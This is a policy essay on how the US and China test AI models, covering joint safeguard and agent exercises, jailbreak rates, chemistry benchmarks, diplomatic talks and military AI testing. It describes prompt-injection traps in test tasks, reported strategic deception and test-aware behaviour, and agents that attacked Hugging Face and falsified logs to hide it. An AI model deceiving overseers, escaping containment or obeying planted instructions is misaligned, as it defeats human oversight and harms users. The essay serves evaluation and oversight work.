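In its next exercise, in February 2025, the network tested whether safeguards work in different languages. Singapore led the exercise and ran the tests on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* that the institutes newly translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to get around the safeguards.

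Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and scores were within roughly 10 to 15% of the English results. Defences against jailbreaks were the weakest. In several languages, including Mandarin, a model sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions.

Singapore ran the Mandarin tests and Australia repeated them on a slightly different computing set-up, with no Chinese institution taking part. This weakens the argument that Western testers need a partner in China to test in Mandarin. Vij and colleagues warn that literal translation isn't enough, because names and situations should fit the culture. Testers in Beijing might know better which payment app a fraudster would name, or which euphemism gets past a filter, and that knowledge would improve the tests.

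A Chinese institute could repeat much of this exercise today without permission. The prompts are in the public repository of Moonshot, Singapore's testing software (unrelated to the Chinese company), and anyone can download both models. Matching its scores to the published ones would be harder, because the results identify the models only as "Model A" and "Model B" and depend on human reviewers, who sometimes changed their judgement when they saw the same prompt again.

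### Testing agents

By July 2025 the network had moved on to testing AI agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* calls this the largest test its members had run. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led the work on hacking.

For the fraud and privacy tests, each agent had simulated tools, such as email, and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly criminal, like obtaining a fake passport. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other.

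These figures count both dangerous behavior and incompetence as failures. An agent had to refuse a criminal task to pass it. On an innocent task, it generally had to finish the job without doing harm, or ask a sensible question first. An agent that couldn't use its email tool could therefore be marked as failing, just like one that stole money. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. A government that published only the pass rate for a rival's model could make an incompetent model look dangerous.

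The testers also disagreed about what counted as harm. Seah and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends a patient's details to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some of their reviewers were more willing than others to set a doubtful case aside instead of marking it pass or fail. American and Chinese testers will need to agree beforehand on how to judge such cases, since even testers from friendly governments differed over them.

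Translation also caused a practical problem, because an agent's tools are programs and somebody has to decide which parts of them to translate. If a translator changes a person's name in the task but not in the tool, the agent searches for a name the tool doesn't contain. The testers checked for this by hand but couldn't try out every translated tool.

They also used two language models as judges, a common way to save labour, and compared them with human reviewers. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36% of tasks and the other on 23 to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, but in Mandarin they were stricter. An agent could therefore look less safe in Mandarin even if it behaved the same way in another language. An American-Chinese comparison that relied on such judges would have this bias, including when both sides used the same judge.

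### Which details matter

For the hacking strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on the 40 Cybench tasks and 79 easier ones, with ten attempts at each. They also changed one setting at a time. The choice of tasks affected the results most. Most small changes had little effect, although they had mattered in the maths exercise. Altering the prompt or removing one tool made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text a model could process added almost no successes.

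Two institutes don't have to match every setting, but they can't know which ones to match until they've tested them. UK AISI advises running a few representative tasks under different settings before starting the full test.

Temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, did matter for at least one of the models. According to the full report, higher temperatures hurt Model E and left Model F largely unaffected, but UK AISI's summary of the same exercise reports the reverse. One of the two documents must have the labels swapped. The network kept the models' names secret to focus attention on methods, which may have worked, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from rerunning the test to find out which document is right.

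The agents also met bugs in the test environment, such as missing files, on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. These bugs may have lowered the scores, but they don't excuse every failure, because a better agent could have found a way around them. Testers need the records of individual runs to notice such bugs, so a partner who receives only the totals can't.

### Who belongs to the network

The network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". It has refocused its work on the science of evaluation, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that Britain now coordinates it. The network published a document on best practice in 2026. UK AISI lists its members as Australia,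 Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

China isn't a member, and no Chinese body appears among the participants in any of the three exercises. It is more surprising that neither of the last two reports lists the United States, which helped lead the maths exercise. The hacking strand did, however, use a version of Cybench that the US government's CAISI had built and made public.

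The United States is still in the network. In December 2025 CAISI hosted a meeting in San Diego where members reached a preliminary consensus on good practice for automated tests. CAISI (2026) says it will use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for sound measurement. A Chinese institute that joined would presumably do the same for China, and a common scoring rule might still work. But if American participation varies this much among allies, a project with China shouldn't depend on CAISI taking part every time.

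### American tests of Chinese models

While the network was testing models together, the US government was also testing Chinese models alone. The DeepSeek results that Knight and Singer cite, such as the 94% success rate for standard jailbreaks, are for the R1-0528 model. DeepSeek has since released newer models, including V4 Pro, which CAISI evaluated in April 2026, so the old percentages don't describe the company's current models well.

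The twelvefold gap in accepting malicious instructions doesn't show how often R1-0528 accepted them. The rates could have been 12% and 1%, or 60% and 5%, and the second pair would worry a company much more. The jailbreak figures are rates, so they are easier to interpret, but they depend on which jailbreaks the testers chose. A developer can train a model to resist the well-known ones without making it much harder for an inventive attacker to jailbreak.

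Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The risk from skilled criminals therefore depends more on what DeepSeek's model can do than on what it refuses to do. The refusal figures are more relevant to ordinary users and to businesses that connect the model to their email and files. Knight and Singer are especially worried about these businesses, because an agent may carry out a malicious instruction with no human watching.

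Such tests can easily become part of the wider dispute between the two governments. Xiao reports that American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models, and that China's national vulnerability database has described a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude. The Chinese company Alibaba then banned Claude internally. She sees these as a pattern of reciprocal measures that could undermine the governments' new dialogue.

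Both accusations come from interested parties, but they aren't equally easy to check. Anyone with enough computing power can download R1-0528 and try the jailbreaks. Claude's weights are secret, so a sceptic has to test the product from outside or rely on Anthropic. A published test of an open model is therefore better evidence than a claim about a closed one, even when a rival government ran the test.

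### Two tests for chemical danger

Chinese researchers have tested foreign models too. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory evaluated 18 language models in seven areas of risk. It found biological and chemical risks in most of them, and warning signs that several would engage in strategic deception. Knight and Singer say these findings match the concerns of leading American developers. Shared concerns give the two countries a reason to test together, but agreeing on how to measure the risks is much harder than agreeing that they exist.

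DualChem, a recent test that the American data company Scale AI developed with CAISI (now CAISSI), covers some of the same topics. It has 600 realistic chemistry questions, such as how to synthesise a substance, whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale wanted to know how much help a novice could get just by asking a model. It tested about 30 advanced models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best got about 67% right. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* adds that models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

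It would be a mistake to put these results side by side and ask which country's test is stricter:

- **Task:** DualChem asks only about chemistry. The Shanghai finding, as Knight and Singer report it, covers biology and chemistry together.
- **Scoring:** DualChem gives the share of correct answers. "Most models pose a risk" is a verdict on each model.
- **Elicitation:** DualChem is about a novice who types in a question. A test that gave the model search tools and ten attempts would tell us about a more determined user, and its scores would probably be higher.
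- **Threshold:** A verdict of "risky" depends on where the tester draws the line. An accuracy of 67% has no such line attached, and it could be harmless or alarming depending on which third of the questions the model got wrong.

Comparing how the Shanghai method and DualChem rank the same models would be more informative than comparing their percentages. If both scored one model far above another, that agreement would be meaningful even though their scales differ. Disagreement wouldn't prove either test wrong, since the American and British hacking tests also ranked o1 differently.

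The Shanghai researchers can't run DualChem on their own because Scale keeps the questions private so that models can't train on them. A Chinese government test would need the same protection. Tighter protection will make each country's results less meaningful to the other.

### What openly released weights make possible

A real comparison could start with hacking tests instead. CAISI's version of Cybench and the British testing software Inspect are both public. The Americans based their Cybench agents for the o1 test on Inspect, and Shanghai AI Laboratory also used it in its own tests. Both institutes could run the same 40 tasks ten times each on the same open Chinese model, without sharing computers or secret information. The tasks are old competition puzzles, so even the full logs would reveal fairly little.

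The numbers would be precise enough to be useful. Most of the uncertainty in the o1 scores came from the choice of tasks, but here both institutes would use the same tasks, leaving only the luck of individual attempts. The standard error for an average success rate over 400 attempts would be at most 2.5 percentage points, or about 3.5 points for the difference between two institutes. A gap of ten points would almost certainly come from the set-up, and the two teams could look for the cause in each other's logs, as the allies did with the maths test. Some of the puzzles may have been in the model's training data, but this would raise both scores alike.

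A closed model is harder to compare in this way. Outsiders who use the released product see it only with its safeguards on, and the developer can change it from one week to the next.

This leaves the two countries with unequal access to each other's models. CAISI can download DeepSeek's open models and test them for as long as it likes, while a Chinese institute has no such access to the best models from OpenAI or Anthropic. If the two countries exchanged access now, the United States would give up more than it gained. If China does start to keep its most capable models closed, that will change, because American testers will have to ask Chinese developers for access.

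## Talks between experts and between governments

At least one Chinese request for access to a closed American model has failed. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model to the public. Its programme to help participants protect their systems has since expanded to 150 organisations in 15 countries, but Anthropic invited no Chinese institution. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that a Chinese think tank asked for access to Mythos and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. They quote Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who calls such access "politically radioactive" in the United States.

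Talks between the two countries have dealt with definitions, risks and plans for emergencies. Experts have held unofficial talks since 2019, and the governments have held a few of their own since 2024. Testing comes up in both, but neither appears to have led to a joint test.

### What the unofficial talks produced

Diplomats call unofficial talks between experts "Track II". The participants can't commit their governments to anything, so they can speak more freely. The longest-running dialogue of this kind on AI began in October 2019 between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Tsinghua centre that Fu Ying leads. China Focus counts 12 rounds, with nearly 40 experts. Two private foundations paid for the dialogue, so it could continue when the governments were barely speaking.

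Its most tangible product is a glossary of AI terms used in national security, published in August 2024 and last updated in January 2026. It gives American and Chinese definitions in parallel and does not address either country's policy. This would help testers somewhat. If a Chinese institute reports that a model has "autonomous capability", an American reader can look up what Chinese experts mean by that. But agreeing on a definition doesn't settle how to measure what it describes. If a model copied itself to a rented server that shut down an hour later because nobody had paid the bill, two testers with the same definition of self-replication could still disagree about whether the model had managed it.

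The International Dialogues on AI Safety involve more computer scientists. The Safe AI Forum, an American group, has convened five sessions since October 2023, two of them in China. In Beijing in March 2024, participants from both countries agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including self-replication without human help and the development of weapons with AI. These red lines would need tests to show when a model is getting close, but no joint test seems to have followed.

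The Shanghai session, on 25 July 2025, dealt with deception by AI systems. Andrew Yao attended, as did the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner. Shanghai AI Laboratory was one of the hosts, and in the same month it reported warning signs of strategic deception in several models. The session probably did not prompt that research, since the laboratory must have planned its tests well before then. More likely, both reflect the same people's concern about deception.

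Researchers from the two countries have also written reports together. Concordia AI and the Carnegie Endowment produced one in August 2024 on how scientists could assess AI's risks internationally. They produced another in March 2025, with a group at Oxford, on AI safety as a global public good. The first Singapore Consensus, published that year, had 88 signatories from 11 countries. Such documents can help set research priorities, but running a test still requires tasks, a scoring rule and a model.

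Officials have made little visible use of this work. China Focus says that no mechanism passes the glossary's definitions to NIST, CAISI's parent body. The essay attributes this to a professional divide in Washington, where the people who attend these dialogues rarely mix with the people who brief congressional committees on AI strategy. Chinese participants' ties to the state also leave Western colleagues unsure whether they are hearing a personal opinion or an official position. The essay suggests that each country's standards body appoint someone to keep in touch with the dialogues. This would cost little, and the exception for standards work in American export law may make it legally easier.

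Yaqi Li, who wrote the essay, has an interest in a hopeful account, having worked in Fudan University's China-US programme and used as evidence a March 2026 meeting at Fudan between Chinese scholars and the Safe AI Forum. Li was gloomier about official talks and warned that the Trump administration might never agree to a framework with China. Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks in May. MacCarthy and Schonander think the announcement about Mythos was the turning point. If they are right, alarm about one model did more to restart official talks than six years of dialogue, although it probably helped that some people on each side already knew their counterparts.

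### From Geneva to Washington

The two governments met in Geneva in May 2024, mainly to discuss military uses of AI. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts, led by officials from the White House and the State Department, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted into politics and trade. This is an American account of what went wrong, and a Chinese participant might say that trade restrictions on chips belonged in the talks.

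The next agreement came out of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models from "nonstate actors" such as criminals and terrorists. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed only that there would be an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, without specifying what it would cover.

MacCarthy and Schonander wanted each country to send senior officials and technical experts from the relevant agencies, and to keep export controls out of the talks. The first AI talks, in New York in September, don't seem to have followed this advice. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's lead on trade, for discussions that also covered tariffs and rare earths. *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that Bessent expected to cover both open and closed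 models.

China's commerce ministry later described the talks as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The ministry gave no details of what was discussed, and the published accounts don't name any professional AI testers.

Putting AI under the trade consultations helps because the officials in charge can reach both presidents. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, stressed at an October panel that Chinese institutions need a "green light from the top". But a quarrel over tariffs or chips could stop the AI talks as well, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

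A few days after the New York talks, Xi made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Their accounts of this and later occasions differ mostly in emphasis:

| Occasion in 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington summit, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet again by November, and a channel for incidents | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet again in November, and a channel for incidents |
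| Bessent's speech in New York, 10 November | Expects an exchange of best practices for testing models before release | No known equivalent |
| Shenzhen meeting, 19 November, and statements the next day | "Joint guardrails" on AI, without details | More communication and coordination on safety risks, with AI always under human control |

The White House said in September that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, uses "artificial intelligence". The difference is harmless in a press release, but a testing agreement has to specify which systems it covers. For example, hardly anyone would call an AI chatbot that answers questions about arthritis "super intelligence".

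### Bessent's sentence about testing

Testing appears in only one of these statements. In prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations, Bessent said that the American side expected the two countries to share good methods for "evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, according to The Straits Times. This is more specific than anything else either government has said publicly about joint testing. But it is one minister's expectation, and it doesn't show that China had agreed. The shared material could be anything from a published guide to the elicitation methods that American testers guard most closely.

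Nine days later Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for cooperation against safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Bessent afterwards described an understanding on military decisions. Neither account mentions testing before release. That may mean very little, because the leaders also had Taiwan, Iran and American farm exports to discuss, and the details of testing would normally be left to the officials' own meeting.

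As of early December, no public report seems to confirm whether that meeting took place, who attended or whether testing came up. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, says that the two sides had confirmed a date of 27 November and had discussed the agenda and participants both in person and online. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still gives only the month. Chinese state media reported September's weekend talks by the following Monday, so a long silence about this round would be mild evidence of a postponement. But a technical meeting without ministers could easily go unreported, and it might be more useful for testing than a meeting with them.

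In the Caixin article, an opinion piece, Gilad Abiri argues that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. Pre-release testing would fit under that topic, but calling it the next one implies that the governments had not yet discussed it.

Other Chinese commentary listed different priorities for the November talks. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, draws on conversations with people close to the negotiations. It lists a shared way of grading risks, rules for reporting incidents and a bigger role for other countries. Testing isn't on the list, although a shared way of grading risks would soon require it.

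The post also proposes consequences for a side that fails to report an incident. MacCarthy and Schonander want an exchange of information without negotiation. Both sides can call their talks a dialogue while wanting quite different things from them, and the disagreement may become visible only when someone has to write the rules.

### The channel for incidents

The incident channel is the most concrete thing the governments have agreed on, but it is still vague. In September they said they would establish it. By the Shenzhen meeting, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* in The Straits Times described an agreement in principle to explore such a mechanism, with its scope unclear. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has said which incidents would count or what each side would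 tell the other.

The experts whom VOA interviewed suggest very different thresholds for using the channel. Triolo would send a warning when an AI agent gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Chan would limit the channel to serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that read some files on a Chinese government server and left would meet only Triolo's threshold. He also notes that each government first needs rules requiring its own companies to report such incidents, and technical staff to handle the reports.

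This matters to testers because a test can cause the incident. The OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a safety exercise, and they falsified logs to hide what they had done. Suppose the same thing happens during an American test of the cyberattack tasks, and the agent gets into a real power company in China. An American official calls Beijing to say that this was an accident during a test and that the laboratory is shutting it down. The call would not prove this, because a government that had ordered a real attack might say the same thing.

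The Chinese official would be more likely to believe the call if Chinese specialists already knew how American laboratories run such tests, what their logs look like and how an agent might escape. An exchange about containment could therefore make the incident channel more credible while revealing few secrets. Having a private copy of the tasks would add little to that credibility. At the Brookings panel, Sheehan asked how to build closed test environments that will actually contain these models. He also suggested comparing ways to test models that behave differently once they recognise a test. Researchers could discuss both subjects without access to the other country's best model.

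The call itself would still reveal to Beijing that an American model can escape from a professional test environment, the sort of disclosure Guest and Williams warn about. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. An official who expects the other side to exploit every report will be slow to call.

### How much more the talks could produce

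American supporters of the talks often stress what the United States could learn. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, told an audience in July that talking gives Americans a view of China's successes and failures in AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her as adding that, without it, the United States would find it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". China Focus similarly argues that Washington should see Track II work as a source of intelligence, not as a concession. This argument is probably effective in Congress, but Chinese officials can also read it in the South China Morning Post, and it gives them a good reason to say as little as possible.

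A more modest argument for talks is that they prevent misunderstandings. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's CSET, told VOA that the easiest gain would be a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home. For testing, that could mean each side learns which dangers the other measures and which it ignores, but not how it measures them.

Chris McGuire, who worked on the US National Security Council, thinks September's results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that cooperation is harder because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. His view deserves some weight because he wants tighter export controls and still favours talking. He would like much more than he expects, and MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as saying that AI safety agreements should eventually put some limits on China's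 AI development and modest ones on American capabilities.

James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, doesn't think arms control is a suitable model at this stage. He said at the Brookings panel that the two countries see the risks differently and that the data needed for such a negotiation don't exist. He considers standards, principles and guidelines more realistic. A common procedure for reporting test results would be one example, and comparable results might in time supply some of the missing data.

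Trump's position is less clear. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, and that he called it "almost completely good" at the Shenzhen summit. Then, on 20 November, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report from the American broadcaster NPR, says he didn't explain what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

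These positions are compatible if he objects to rules made by many countries but not to an arrangement between two. That would leave room for exchanges on testing between CAISI and a Chinese institute, but less for the wider participation that the Chinese post called for. But a policy that changed this much in two months could be reversed just as fast. Chan told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to approve the talks (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were only about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. If Chan is right, Trump may become less willing to approve talks as the lead shrinks.

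Chinese scholars have noticed the same motive. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, says the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. He is right, and Bessent says so fairly openly. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Bessent leads the talks, so a Chinese laboratory that hears this may wonder what he would do with its test results.

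Still, influential Chinese experts seem to want safety work with the United States, as long as it doesn't slow China down. Turkish technology site DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* describes a forum in Hong Kong shortly after Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman published new calls for caution on 30 November. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, said development comes first and restrictions should target systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports. Both proposals would require tests but would not require anyone to stop building AI.

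Many of the people who assess these talks also have a stake in them. Chan works at Brookings, which published MacCarthy and Schonander's article and runs the American half of the oldest unofficial dialogue. Xiao and Sun Chenghao work at the Tsinghua centre that runs the Chinese half. Sun told The Straits Times that the real measure of the summits is whether they lead to working arrangements. These people know the subject unusually well, but they are unlikely to be the first to call the meetings a waste of time. Sun's standard is a fair one. On testing, a working arrangement would need at least a named office in each country, a date and a method that both have agreed to compare, and neither government has announced any of these.

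## Testing of military AI

The two governments have gone further on military AI than on testing civilian models, at least in words. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026, by Bessent's account, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions more generally. Neither commitment covers how armies should test software that aims weapons or advises commanders. Such software is harder to test than a chatbot, and armies have better reasons to keep the tests secret.

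### Why weapons need their own tests

Suppose a navy wants to use 50 uncrewed armed boats that rely on cameras and radar to tell warships from fishing boats. If each boat passes 200 fishing boats a day, the fleet makes 10,000 judgements a day, and an error rate of one in 10,000 would mean mistaking a fishing boat for a warship about once a day. To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower than that, the navy would need roughly 30,000 trials without a mistake, because a fleet with exactly that error rate would have about a 5% chance of getting through them all.

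Trials of autonomous boats also have to resemble war. Conditions likely to confuse the software, such as a half-sunk trawler at dusk, are rare on most days at sea, but an enemy will create them on purpose. A captain who learns that the boats ignore anything with fishing lights will put fishing lights on his warship. A civilian tester can reasonably report an average over typical questions, but a navy has to worry about the worst case because an enemy is looking for it.

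Realistic data are scarce too. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, a set of recommendations on military testing, says that armies get few chances to observe military targets and that adversaries try to stop them from doing so. It accepts that testers may have to add synthetic data, but a simulated warship has only the features its programmers thought of.

Finally, AI systems can get frequent updates, and some keep learning after an army starts using them, according to *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a summary from the Washington think tank CNAS. After an update, the 30,000 trials strictly apply only to the boat's earlier software. The navy can rerun them cheaply in a simulator, but rerunning them at sea is expensive.

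### What the American rules require

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Testers must try such weapons in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, and look for unexpected behaviour. If a weapon uses AI, they must also confirm that its algorithms can be quickly reprogrammed with new data. After a software change, they must check that critical safety features still work, and the military service that owns the weapon must keep watching for changes that call for new tests.

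Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. A substantially changed version needs both approvals again. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks and fire at objects, not people. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need. As written, the waiver doesn't cover the testing rules, which are in a different section.

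The patrol boats would need both approvals if they hunted enemy ships by themselves. But the directive doesn't apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, such as military software for breaking into a power company's network.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. That is fair if it means that the directive sets no pass mark, since it has general requirements for AI but leaves officials to work out minimum levels of reliability. Under the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. The published rules don't specify how many unintended attacks, such as a navy hitting fishing boats, would be acceptable.

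In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to these rules within 90 days and a review every year. No new version seems to have appeared by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text apparently still applies. The Pentagon has also said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

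The revision may determine how much software has to pass these tests. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that people still picture a drone when they read "autonomous weapon", although the software that assigns targets to hundreds of drones may soon make the lethal decision. It recommends that the definition explicitly cover that software. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* instead recommends tightening the existing terms, because different groups already use them to mean different things. Such differences would also complicate an exchange with China, because the two armies could truthfully say that they test all their autonomous weapons but mean different machines.

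The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after deployment, as Pentagon guidelines from 2021 encourage. The office that helps teach those guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department, and some were at an early stage, but these answers don't suggest that monitoring is routine.

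The Pentagon is moving quickly to set up a new command for drones and robots. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to have it ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027. The milestones in the article cover guidance, careers, legal powers and the choice of a commander, but not testing, which other documents may address.

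### How much outsiders can read about Chinese tests

China doesn't appear to have published anything like Directive 3000.09. Its official papers on the subject are mostly written for diplomats. A Chinese working paper for a UN weapons convention, held in the library of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025), mentions a position paper on regulating military uses of AI and another on AI ethics. A white paper on arms control from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also presents the country's position on the security governance of AI. These papers show what China wants other governments to accept, but they are a poor guide to how much effort Chinese testers put into trying to fool military AI systems.

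Articles by Chinese military researchers are more useful. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 of them from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles. People in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) or its academies wrote 20 of the 59, and engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16. The writers seemed worried about weak military standards, poor testing and evaluation, and the handling of military data. Many had misgivings about using untrustworthy AI in war, because it could escalate a conflict, kill civilians or fire on friendly forces.

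Some of this is Bresnick's interpretation. Open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, so he treated recommendations for the future as evidence of present shortcomings. That is a sensible way to read a cautious author, but an American engineer with no complaint about the Pentagon might also recommend better tests. Bresnick adds that the authors may not know about the latest secret work, that censorship may have removed some articles, and that he can't say whether commanders listen to the authors. The articles are at least four years old.

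An earlier CSET study used 58 articles from 2016 to 2020, on the grounds that high-level plans are poor indicators of how AI develops in practice. Purchasing notices are another public source. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* found that most of the notices it studied had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes and experiments. A notice shows what the PLA wants to buy, but not whether the product passed its tests or whether failing them would have kept it out of use.

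*AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, published by the American research organisation NBR, also describes poor reliability and a lack of trustworthy data as obstacles to using AI to help command troops. It suggests that Chinese leaders may want such systems anyway if they think corrupt officers are disloyal. That would be a reason to adopt software before it is ready, and engineers are unlikely to mention it in their articles.

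These four studies provide decent evidence that Chinese specialists know why military AI is hard to test, but none of them includes a test result. Three of the four, counting Bresnick's, come from CSET, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

### The proposal to compare testing practice

In *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, a 2019 brief for CSET, Imbrie and Kania suggested a way for rivals to discuss such problems. A shorter CSET article, *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI*, sets out the steps. The United States, China and Russia would begin with common definitions, then compare good practice on fairly harmless subjects, such as checking the software of autonomous vehicles. Discussions of testing could later extend to the armed forces. If that worked, governments could share research that makes accidental use of weapons less likely, as the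 United States had done with electronic locks for nuclear weapons.

Imbrie and Kania acknowledged the main drawback of such exchanges, which is that more reliable AI may reach a rival's armed forces sooner. RAND later raised the same concern. They left for later research how much each country lets safety worries delay a weapon. Without knowing that, it is hard to tell whether an exchange would prevent more accidents than it caused. Imbrie and Kania also noted that no single American office seemed to keep track of all the existing dialogues, so one set of experts might not know what another had learned or given away.

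CNAS (2021) assessed possible confidence-building measures for military AI, including the drawbacks of each. These are steps that make a rival's conduct easier to understand and predict. Xiao supports exploring such measures between the United States and China. Participants in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue have also written about military AI, including Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. European and Chinese experts held four rounds of talks in 2024 and 2025, according to CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

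American, Indian, European and Chinese experts produced the most detailed result on testing, a white paper completed in December 2024 after nearly two years of unofficial discussion. CNAS lists the paper's 22 recommended practices. They include testing under conditions close to those of real use, explaining how testers know that a simulation is accurate, looking for new hazards before a system moves to a different setting, and identifying possible catastrophic errors, especially in strategic command systems.

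Much of this resembles Directive 3000.09, so American and Chinese specialists may not disagree much about principles, though agreeing that testing should be continual requires no concessions. Two of the practices are more demanding, because they call for governments to publish parts of their testing process and to tell each other what they have learned from building and using military AI. The paper binds neither the United States nor China, and China in particular would have to publish a lot to follow it.

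### What rivals could exchange

The patrol boats show where an exchange would have to stop:

| Material | Example | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Test against an enemy who adapts | Improve its own tests |
| Review stages | Which officials approve a new version, and after which tests | Copy the procedure |
| Accident lessons | After an update, rerun the old trials in poor light | Avoid the same mistake |
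| Performance limits | The distance at which the camera stops recognising ships | Attack from farther away |
| Test data | Recordings of warships from the trials | Learn what the boats can recognise and train its own system |
| Known weaknesses | The pattern of lights that fools the software | Fool it |

Principles and review stages are easy to share, and the American ones are already public. Washington would therefore learn more than Beijing from an equal exchange, whereas the usual worry about civilian testing is that Beijing would learn more. Chinese officials might want something in return, and they could point out that the Pentagon says little about how it applies its own directive.

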